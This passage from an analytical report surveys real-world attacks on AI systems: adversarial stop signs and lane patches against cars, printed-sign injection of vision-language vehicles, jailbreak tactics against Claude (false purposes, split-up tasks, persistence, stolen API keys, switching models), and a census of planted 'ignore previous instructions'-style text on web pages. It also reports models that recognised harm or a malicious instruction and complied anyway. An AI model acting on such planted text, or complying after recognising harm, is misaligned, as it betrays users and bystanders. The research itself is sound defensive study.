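CaraComp's *Age Verification for Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that a face scan estimated a 12-year-old's age as 15, and illustrates the story with a child who has a drawn-on moustache. If a moustache caused that error, the child fooled the model by altering its input. But a face scan estimates age from appearance, so it can also misjudge a child who isn't trying to fool it. If a site finds an underage user, it may have no way to tell a successful trick from an ordinary mistake. Age checks therefore provide evidence that real users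 try to fool them, sometimes successfully, but no reliable count.

### Tyres on bombers

Some weapons find their targets by comparing what a camera sees with stored pictures. In 2023, satellite photographs showed Russian bombers parked with car tyres spread over their wings. Many observers guessed that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation: tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft.

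If that was the purpose, the tyres are adversarial examples in the broad sense. The camera works normally, but the aircraft's owner has changed the scene so that software will misread it. The owner has no reason to make the change subtle, since a person can still see a bomber in the satellite photograph. Camouflage also changes a scene to mislead whoever views it, but these tyres hardly fool a human analyst, so they make sense mainly against software.

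Moore explained what the tyres were for, but this does not show that any missile missed because of them. Some older weapons match images using fixed rules instead of a trained model, so confusing one of those with tyres would not be an attack on machine learning. The evidence suggests that an attack was attempted under real conditions, but its effect is unknown.

### Artists who alter their own pictures

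Artists can alter their own pictures to protect against imitation by image generators. A generator can learn to imitate an artist after further training on a few of the artist's pictures. In 2023, Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a free program that artists use to alter their work before putting it online.

Glaze first picks a style very different from the artist's and makes a copy of the picture in that style. It then searches for a small change to the original that makes a model's internal representation of it resemble that of the copy. It limits this change using a measure of what people notice, so the picture still looks much as the artist intended. A generator trained on the result should learn the wrong style. Nightshade, a later and more aggressive tool from the same group, alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them learns a false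 association, such as linking the word "dog" with the appearance of a cat.

These tools are a form of poisoning because they act on a model's training, and they don't involve replacing a camera feed. They fit the standard rules for adversarial images more closely than any fraud in this section, because the artist starts from a given picture, needs the change to be almost invisible to viewers, and uses software that optimises it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such a case and found none. Artists come close, because a visibly damaged picture is worth less to them.

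The Chicago group has reported millions of downloads of Glaze, which makes it one of the largest uses of optimised image changes outside research. Download counts do not measure how well Glaze protects pictures. Companies rarely disclose which pictures they trained on, so outsiders can seldom tell whether an altered picture affected a commercial model.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Robert Hönig and colleagues found in laboratory tests that simple, widely available image processing could defeat Glaze and similar tools. Most attackers can adapt when defenses improve, as a spammer does by changing the next picture to get past a better filter. An artist can't update copies that other people have already downloaded, so anyone who wants to train on those copies can wait for a better way to remove the perturbations.

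## Why does fooling a vision model not always fool a car?

An image filter usually processes one picture at a time. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it many times, from changing distances and angles. A detector finds the sign in each frame, a tracker links the detections across frames, a planner calculates where to stop, and a controller works the brakes. An attack that makes the detector miss or misread the sign succeeds against the model, but it succeeds against the system only if the car then does something wrong, such as crossing the stop line.

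### Early demonstrations on signs and lane markings

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known doctored stop sign, a real sign with black and white stickers that looked like graffiti. A classifier mislabelled it as the attackers intended in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had built the classifier themselves, had full access to it, and cropped each picture to the sign before classification.

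In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the same pictures and videos through two standard detectors. Both found the doctored signs about as well as ordinary ones. A detector has to locate the sign in a whole street scene, and the box it draws is rarely exact, so the stickers reach the labelling step at varying positions and sizes. Close cropping had removed most of that variation. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry made physical objects that did fool detectors, but their method needed large changes.

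Other teams tested cars already on sale. In Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), stickers on the road led Tesla's driver-assistance system to steer into the oncoming lane. Tesla called this "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override the system at any time, the South China Morning Post reported. That reply is weakened by a later study by Sato and colleagues, cited in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane within the time a driver takes to react.

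In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that two 2016 Teslas had read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The team began with several stickers and found that a short strip of black tape was enough. In a further test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph under cruise control before the tester braked. The attack affected the car's driving, but it seemed to work only on the first version of the cruise-control feature, at the moment the driver switched it on. A 2020 car with a newer camera did not appear vulnerable in very limited tests. McAfee described the work as "highly academic".

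### Why a missed sign may not matter

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how attacks on a vision model affect the whole driving system. They printed doctored stop signs from earlier research, filmed them outdoors at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and recorded how often four detectors missed them. They then fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but the simulated car did not cross the stop line in any run at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

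The detectors mostly missed the signs when the car was still too far away to need to brake. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack cut the detection rate at 20 to 25 metres from 80.1% to 38.2%, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, early enough for the car to stop.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect, because the average includes distances at which that detector could not find an ordinary stop sign either. Its average miss rate on the unaltered sign, calculated the same way, is about 66%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

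A better-designed attack can close much of the gap. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and the distances that matter, the rate of stop-sign violations in simulation rose by around 70 percentage points.

### Tests on four commercial cars

The same group then tested whether published attacks work on the sign recognition in commercially available cars (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

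The cars' software was closed, so the team used transfer attacks. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs, including one by Eykholt and colleagues, and prepared each on two stand-in models, which gave six doctored designs for each type of sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, so there were 30 combinations of design and function to test. The researchers drove each test three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

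| Car and sign | Designs that hid the sign | Car remembered a sign that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the same methods had averaged 51.6% in transfer attacks in the original papers. Despite the low overall rate, Car 2 had a serious weakness, since both successful designs hid the stop sign from it on all three runs.

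Results on academic models poorly predicted which attacks would work on the cars. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed every time, although its inventors had used it successfully on an unnamed commercial vehicle. One of the two successes came from the method with the lowest rate, 18.9%.

Each test had only three runs, so an attack that worked half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. Driving at 5 mph also gives a car far longer to spot a sign than it would have in traffic, which probably makes the sign harder to hide. And the tests measured what the car displayed, so a successful attack doesn't mean the car would have run a stop sign.

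Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. The estimate is too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### How cars remember signs

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the researchers parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. In every test, three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for no more than about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

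This makes hiding a sign much harder, because one successful detection is enough for the car to remember it. The attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign. If it succeeds with probability p at each of m moments, and the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

pᵐ

If an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of 20 moments, its chance of hiding the sign at all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To succeed at all 20 nine times out of ten, the attacker would need about a 99.5% chance at each moment.

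The number of moments depends on the car. Wang and colleagues calculate it as

m = d / (v × t)

where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the shortest time it needs to register a sign. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, so 20 moments would mean a new chance to register the sign every ninth of a second. If the car needed a full second, there would be only about two moments, and the same attack would succeed about 80% of the time. The tests showed only that t was at most one second, so the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second.

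Real frames are not independent. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same stickers in the same light from nearly the same angle, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. If every frame gave the same result, an attack with a 90% success rate would hide the sign 90% of the time. For similar frames, the true chance of hiding the sign should lie between 12% and 90%. The 2023 simulation also randomized each frame's result independently, so it may have understated the attacks' effectiveness.

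A car's view of a sign changes a lot as it approaches, though. The method by Eykholt and colleagues, tested on a model that the attacker knew fully, hid the sign in 99.9% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. Its average fell from 56.8% to 6.6% once the researchers allowed for memory. With the same adjustment, another method's average fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. For transfer attacks on six academic models, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is closer to the result on the cars.

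Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Car 1 had none and resisted all six designs, while the only car fooled by any design had memory. The researchers call memory one potential major factor, but they couldn't test others because the software was closed.

### Why false signs are easier

Sign memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. One false detection may be enough, since the car will then remember the sign. If the moments are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once grows with each one, as it does for a user who keeps resending a jailbreak prompt. An attack with a 10% chance of working at each of 20 moments would work at least once about 88% of the time. Correlation between frames reduces this advantage, because an attack that fails on one frame tends to fail on the next.

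Wang and colleagues compared a hiding attack and a false-sign attack from the same earlier paper, on a model the attacker knew fully. Averaged over frames, the hiding attack was about three times as successful. When they accounted for memory, the false-sign attack was more successful, at 87.6% against 45.1%. They calculated these figures from academic models and did not try false signs on the four cars.

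McAfee's altered speed limit was a third kind of attack, which changes one sign into another. To fool a car that remembers signs, this attack would have to work close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones, or at a distance if the car keeps its first reading.

### Interference on public roads

Researchers made all the doctored signs and lane markings described so far, so the strongest of this evidence is a demonstration on a deployed product. Tesla said in response to the Keen Lab report that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by the research, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot Hack Raises New Self-Driving Car Concerns*. Tesla has an interest in saying so, and its 2019 statement covers only one set of attacks. A driver who sees the wrong speed limit on the dashboard may also assume the car has made an ordinary mistake rather than suspect an attack.

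Cars do make such mistakes without an attacker. In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

There is much better evidence of crude interference. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, describes a man in Denver who has been pulling his Toyota in front of Waymo's cars, boxing them in with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. Police count about 30 eggings since the service began there in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000, but a spokesman for the district attorney said the office saw no crime because there was no damage.

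The cones stop the car without fooling its vision model. The model correctly recognises a cone, so a test of its accuracy would record no error. The car then treats the space around the cone as closed and stops, as its designers intended. The attacker is exploiting that rule, which anyone can do using only a cone.

Other attackers vandalise the car instead of targeting its software. Tangermann also lists robotaxis that people have set on fire, covered in graffiti or left with slashed tyres. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 over an attack on a Waymo that a bystander filmed. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandalism that left a passenger helpless inside the car.

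Covering a stop sign with a bag also gets around sign memory, because the car never detects the sign and so has nothing to remember, unless the sign is on a stored map.

### Vehicles that read instructions

Some experimental vehicles use vision-language models, which can interpret a scene and explain a decision in words. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says these systems show promise in unexpected situations but describes printed adversarial patches as a major concern. Attackers can also use signs with readable instructions, like the sticker on the stop sign in the third section.

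*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested printed signs on a small robot car. Another robot blocked the way, so the right decision was to stop. When GPT-4o controlled the car, it wrongly chose to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other robot, and 92.5% with a sign at the side. A smaller open model, InternVL, gave the wrong command in 17.4% of cases without a sign and 42.1% to 54.3% with one. In one explanation, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then took the sign as evidence that doing so was safe.

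Most of these results show only whether the attack fooled the model, because the researchers scored the command it gave for each photograph. They also tested a complete drone flight in a simulator. The drone always chose the safer of two roofs until they added a misleading sign, after which it landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs. The researchers built these systems themselves around general-purpose models that are now old, and assumed that the attacker knew the system's standing instructions. These laboratory results don't show how a commercial robotaxi would respond.

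Training a vehicle to ignore all written instructions would create a different danger, because it would also ignore road signs. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, an unprotected driving model followed a billboard's instruction to turn right. In another scene, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. A safe vehicle has to disregard the billboard and obey the road sign, even though both reach it as words in an image.

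## How do people misuse language models directly?

When the user is the attacker, the company that runs the model holds most of the evidence, because it can inspect the conversations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have teams that look for malicious users, ban their accounts and publish selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls it Anthropic's most detailed account of how people have misused its model, Claude.

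Some of the attackers did serious damage. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted European political parties, news outlets and think-tanks, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The harm in both cases is confirmed, although the confirmation comes from Anthropic, which names few victims.

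Anthropic describes five hacking campaigns at length, including these two, but doesn't explain why Claude didn't refuse to help the attackers. It explains more about other users. All the cases in this table come from Anthropic, which published the first in November 2025 and the rest in September 2026.

| Case | Reported scale | How the user got help |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Chinese state hackers | About 30 targets, a few successful break-ins | False account of purpose, work split into parts |
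| Weapons developers in Yemen | Three rocket and missile programmes | Hidden purpose, work split into parts |
| Spyware developer in Iran | Free accounts under 16 organisations | Work split into parts |
| User linked to Chinese police | Ten private citizens named as targets | Asking again after a refusal |
| Dating apps run from China | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | Instructions that looked like ordinary role-play |
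| Hacktivist in Europe | At least 14 of 42 targets entered | Stolen access, with no explanation of why Claude complied |
| Platform for virus researchers | Dozens of researchers | Disguised access, and another model for refused requests |
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | No sign that the user had to defeat a safeguard |

### False purposes and split-up work

The suspected Chinese hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company. They also gave it the attack in small pieces that each looked harmless. Google (2025) describes similar lies by people who posed as students or researchers to get past safeguards, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked groups that invented expert roles and scenarios.

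The group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and concealed its purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

In the Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the project into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown. Rando and colleagues had warned of this weakness in jailbreak defences.

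In the dating apps, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, chatting with users who thought they were talking to humans. The operator's instructions read like those of a legitimate companion app, and no single conversation revealed how the business made its money. This only partly excuses the failure of the safeguards, because in a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its reasoning and still stayed in character.

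Some users got past refusals simply by persisting. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese user whose work was suppressing dissent, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten people for the authorities to "control". A company selling election manipulation in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording.

Other users did not get past the model's refusals. For example, a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

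### Stolen accounts

A business that builds software on a language model usually connects to it with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who finds the key can use the model at that customer's expense. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

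Stolen access defeats the safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is. The provider sees the activity under a legitimate customer's name, and if it cuts off the stolen key, the attacker can switch to another. Stolen access doesn't make the model more likely to help, since the same safety training applies regardless of who pays.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used stolen customer keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service, built software to get around the service's content controls, and sold access to other people. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that users of the scheme had made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. These are one party's allegations in a civil case, though the court let Microsoft seize a website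 that the group relied on. If they are accurate, the group needed both stolen access and a way past the filters.

Attackers can also break into a victim's cloud account and run up its bill for AI services. SecurityBrief describes an intrusion that Google investigated, in which someone used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account, turned on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run them.

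Many people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude buy access from resellers, some of whom rely on stolen keys. Zhou and colleagues point out that resellers' customers normally can't verify which model they are using. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude, sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers.

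### Criminal services and models without safeguards

A criminal can also pay someone else to get around the safeguards. In a 2024 study, Lin and colleagues examined 212 malicious services built on language models, which they found on underground markets and public hosting sites. According to *Beware EviLLM*, some suppliers of such services pass the customer's request to a public model inside a jailbreak prompt, while others train and host their own model without guardrails. Lin and colleagues identified eight underlying models and collected 182 jailbreak prompts.

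The prompts are direct evidence that people outside research use jailbreaks, and that one person's jailbreak can serve many customers who couldn't write their own. But 212 is the number of services offered, and it doesn't show how many people used them, whether they worked as advertised, or how many victims there were. The study also predates the agents that carried out the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

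Users who fail with a well-protected model often move to one with weaker safeguards. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries covert access to American models. The platform's developer later routed sensitive biology questions to more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if any of those questions reached Claude.

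Similarly, according to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best-protected public model, and switched to an older Claude and a rival company's model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also finds that malicious users may use different models at different stages of an operation. A successful refusal therefore prevents misuse of only one model, and how much it protects the public depends on how good the next available model is.

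### No optimised prompts so far

No developer has attributed any of these cases to a mathematically optimised prompt. The attackers lied, split up their work, persisted, stole access or changed models.

The closest thing to an optimised attack came from a lab trying to copy Claude. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of covertly distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The labs particularly wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract this reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

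This was a systematic search, and a low success rate was enough, as it is when someone resends a jailbreak. But Anthropic doesn't describe any calculation that improved the prompts from one attempt to the next. The lab also wanted training data, whereas a typical jailbreaker wants a forbidden answer.

Google (2026) reported in February that it had not seen advanced hacking groups, which are often state-backed, attack leading models directly, but that private companies frequently tried to copy those models.

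For closed services, this lack of reported cases is fairly good evidence that the older kind of optimised prompt is rare. An investigator reading a suspect's conversations would probably notice a gibberish string like those of Zou and colleagues. Newer automated attacks produce fluent text, and an investigator may not be able to tell whether a person or a program wrote it. With downloadable models, no provider can inspect the conversations. Optimised prompts may be rare there too, because retraining the model makes them unnecessary.

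### How much misuse needs a jailbreak?

Developers have not published the share of misuse that depends on defeating a safeguard. Their cases suggest that a large part does not.

In late 2025, government-backed hackers used AI to write code, gather information about targets and research publicly known software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026). Honest programmers, journalists and security staff ask for the same kinds of help every day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that malicious users were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. One example was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work more efficiently and make fewer errors.

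The Kenyan case shows how hard it can be to block serious misuse without also blocking less serious uses. The user had Claude turn talking points into batches of 50 posts that looked like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. Some batches praised a government minister, and others, written from exactly the same template, promoted shops. A safeguard that blocked the political posts based on the task would also have blocked the advertising, which may be deceptive but is much less serious.

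Some users needed no jailbreak because the model helped them even though their purpose was plain. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to write briefings that openly described a plan to evade European trade controls. A Chinese state security bureau used it to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and turned the procedure into a manual for other staff. Anthropic admits that in one of its Chinese surveillance cases, the model complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

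Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. This figure shows what the users wanted, but not whether they needed a jailbreak to get it. Some may have asked for code that a legitimate security tester could also use.

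### Does the answer have to give real help?

One objection to counting jailbreaks is that a forbidden answer matters only if it helps someone do harm. A user who tricks a model into repeating what a search engine would have found gains nothing. Several of Anthropic's cases support this. A researcher who planned risky experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of the content investigators found attracted little visible interest from real readers.

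The objection treats a model as a source of information, but an agent does the work itself. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude's coding tool to automate nearly every part of an extortion scheme. Claude decided which files to steal and used the victims' financial records to work out suitable ransoms. According to *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025), the scheme hit 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services.

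People who lack the skill to judge and apply a model's advice may still be able to carry out an attack with an agent. According to Anthropic, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the model. In one of their intrusions, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case from Google in which agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

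Google has also found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with the help of AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google announced the finding in May 2026 and said it was the first such case it had identified. It thinks it may have found the exploit in time to prevent a large attack.

The reply answers the simple form of the objection, but it doesn't show how much harm AI has added. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. In *Google*, a story for The Hill, Mancini (2026) quotes the company's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that autonomous attacks exploit unfixed flaws much faster and on a larger scale, and do not depend on "groundbreaking methods". Anthropic likewise found that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them, and that in several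 of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. Anthropic tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth AI added to each attack, but it has no comparable group of attackers who worked without AI.

### What the developers cannot see

Anthropic states that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them for being notable and new. They show what some users have managed to do, but not how common each method is. The 832 banned accounts are also a biased sample, because they include only users whom Anthropic caught. Neither source would include a method that reliably escapes detection.

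Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. The research project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently identified the people involved. In July 2026 Microsoft published an account of a technique that Russian spies used to attack hotel guests over Wi-Fi. Anthropic had seen the same group develop that technique with Claude. This is good evidence that the operations were real. But only Anthropic and the attackers have the conversations, so only they can know how much Claude contributed and whether its safeguards worked.

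Anthropic also has commercial interests in what it publishes. The labs it accuses of copying Claude are its competitors. It reports no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models apart from one distillation case, which could mean that their safeguards work well or that the people who defeated them weren't detected. But the report also describes many failures that Anthropic could have left out, and these admissions are more credible than the successes it reports.

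The largest gap concerns models that people run on their own computers. One consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. Anthropic found the consultant because the engineering work went through Claude. But the finished system writes its dossiers with a model on local machines, where Anthropic can't see them, and banning the consultant's account did not affect it.

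## How common are planted instructions on the web, and do models follow them?

Only the company that runs a chatbot can read most of its conversations, but anyone can search public web pages for instructions aimed at AI. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages.

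Most of these came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The rest came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The study first appeared in April 2026, and a November revision kept the same totals but estimated prevalence from Common Crawl alone. The Common Crawl data contained 12,075 of the instructions, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website). That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

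An agent that read pages at random would therefore rarely encounter a planted instruction, but agents visit some kinds of sites more than others. The rate was low among the 10,000 most popular sites and highest among those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Job listings and shopping sites, which people send agents to, had higher rates than usual even near the top of the ranking.

### Who plants them

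The search used 3,963 phrases, many of them different ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. More than half of the matches in Common Crawl came from harmless text, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, and the researchers removed these by hand. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, a line of technical information that a server sends before the page, because these phrases have no ordinary reason to appear there. Headers account for 51% of the confirmed instances.

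Much of the total is repetition. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions into 363 templates, and 54 of these made up 95% of all instances. One template appeared 1,262 times on a single host. Counting hosts instead of instances only partly corrects for this, because another template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the collection.

Site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions in Common Crawl on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders had posted on somebody else's platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Most of the instructions therefore differ from many accounts of indirect injection, in which a stranger slips text into a site that the victim trusts. Although nobody had to break into a site to plant them, they still fit the definition because the operator is a third party to whoever sent the agent.

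Many of the planted instructions have been online for a long time. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained a planted instruction. This figure excludes instructions planted and removed before October 2025. When the researchers revisited the pages with instructions in the main HTML in January 2026, about a third of those instructions were gone.

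### What the instructions ask for

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | What the author wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Usually nonsense or endless output from the model |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | 1,795 | No copying of personal details or copyright material |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | A response that reveals an AI visitor |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | A change of task, for no evident reason |
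| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, citations or a good review |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | The system prompt or secret keys |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and protecting content as defensive, but the same people often do both. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had instructions of both kinds. A writer who asks a scraper for random numbers may only want it to go away.

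The more worrying purposes are rare. Only 157 instances were instructions to run a command, such as deleting a database, and 48 promoted a job candidate. These can still matter if they reach a system with more access, since a customer-support agent may have access to private records that a search crawler lacks.

About 87% of the instructions counted as hidden from readers. Some were in headers, code comments or other places that browsers don't display, and others were in tiny or faint text. Text counted as faint if its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, although many people can read text somewhat fainter than that.

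### Do models follow them?

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different planted instructions at random, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, 5,200 runs in total, and read each answer to see whether the model had obeyed the planted instruction instead.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
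|---|---|---|
| Plain text of the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models, with up to about eight billion parameters, followed planted instructions in 4.2% of runs. Their rate was 8% when they read plain text, the highest in the study. The only two closed models tested, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the instructions in five of 800 runs, or 0.6%.

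The researchers attribute the gap between formats to clues in the HTML. When a model receives the HTML, its input shows that an instruction is in a comment or has a font size of zero. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

Part of the gap arises because HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and many were too long for some of the models to process. Runs that crashed as a result count as failed attacks, even though the models did not resist the instructions. Leaving out these runs raises compliance on raw responses from 0.2% to about 0.3%, and on HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

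That correction may be too small, because small models were both the most likely to obey and the most sensitive to long inputs. But even if all the failed runs had instead complied at 8%, the rate for small models on plain text, the totals would be about 2.3% for raw responses and 2.7% for HTML, still below 3.9%. So input length explains some of the difference, but probably not all.

The plain-text figure could also be too low because, of the four formats, the study describes only the raw response as including headers. If the sample included instructions from headers, models given plain text never received them, and those runs could not have succeeded. The same would happen in any product that passes a model only the text of a page, so a large share of the instructions on the web may never reach their intended models.

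The models in the test also had only one task, writing a summary, and no tools. An instruction to rank one candidate above the rest can have little effect on a model that isn't ranking candidates, and a model without tools can't follow an instruction to delete a database. An agent with tools and more varied tasks might be easier or harder to mislead.

These low rates reflect the limited effort of the people who planted the text more than what a determined attacker could achieve. Most of the instructions on the web are fixed strings copied from somewhere else, and few of the people who planted them probably saw how a model responded. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails also rarely worked at first, but they succeeded in nearly every scenario once an automated attacker had rewritten them after each failure.

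Closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of runs and small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway.

### What a keyword search misses

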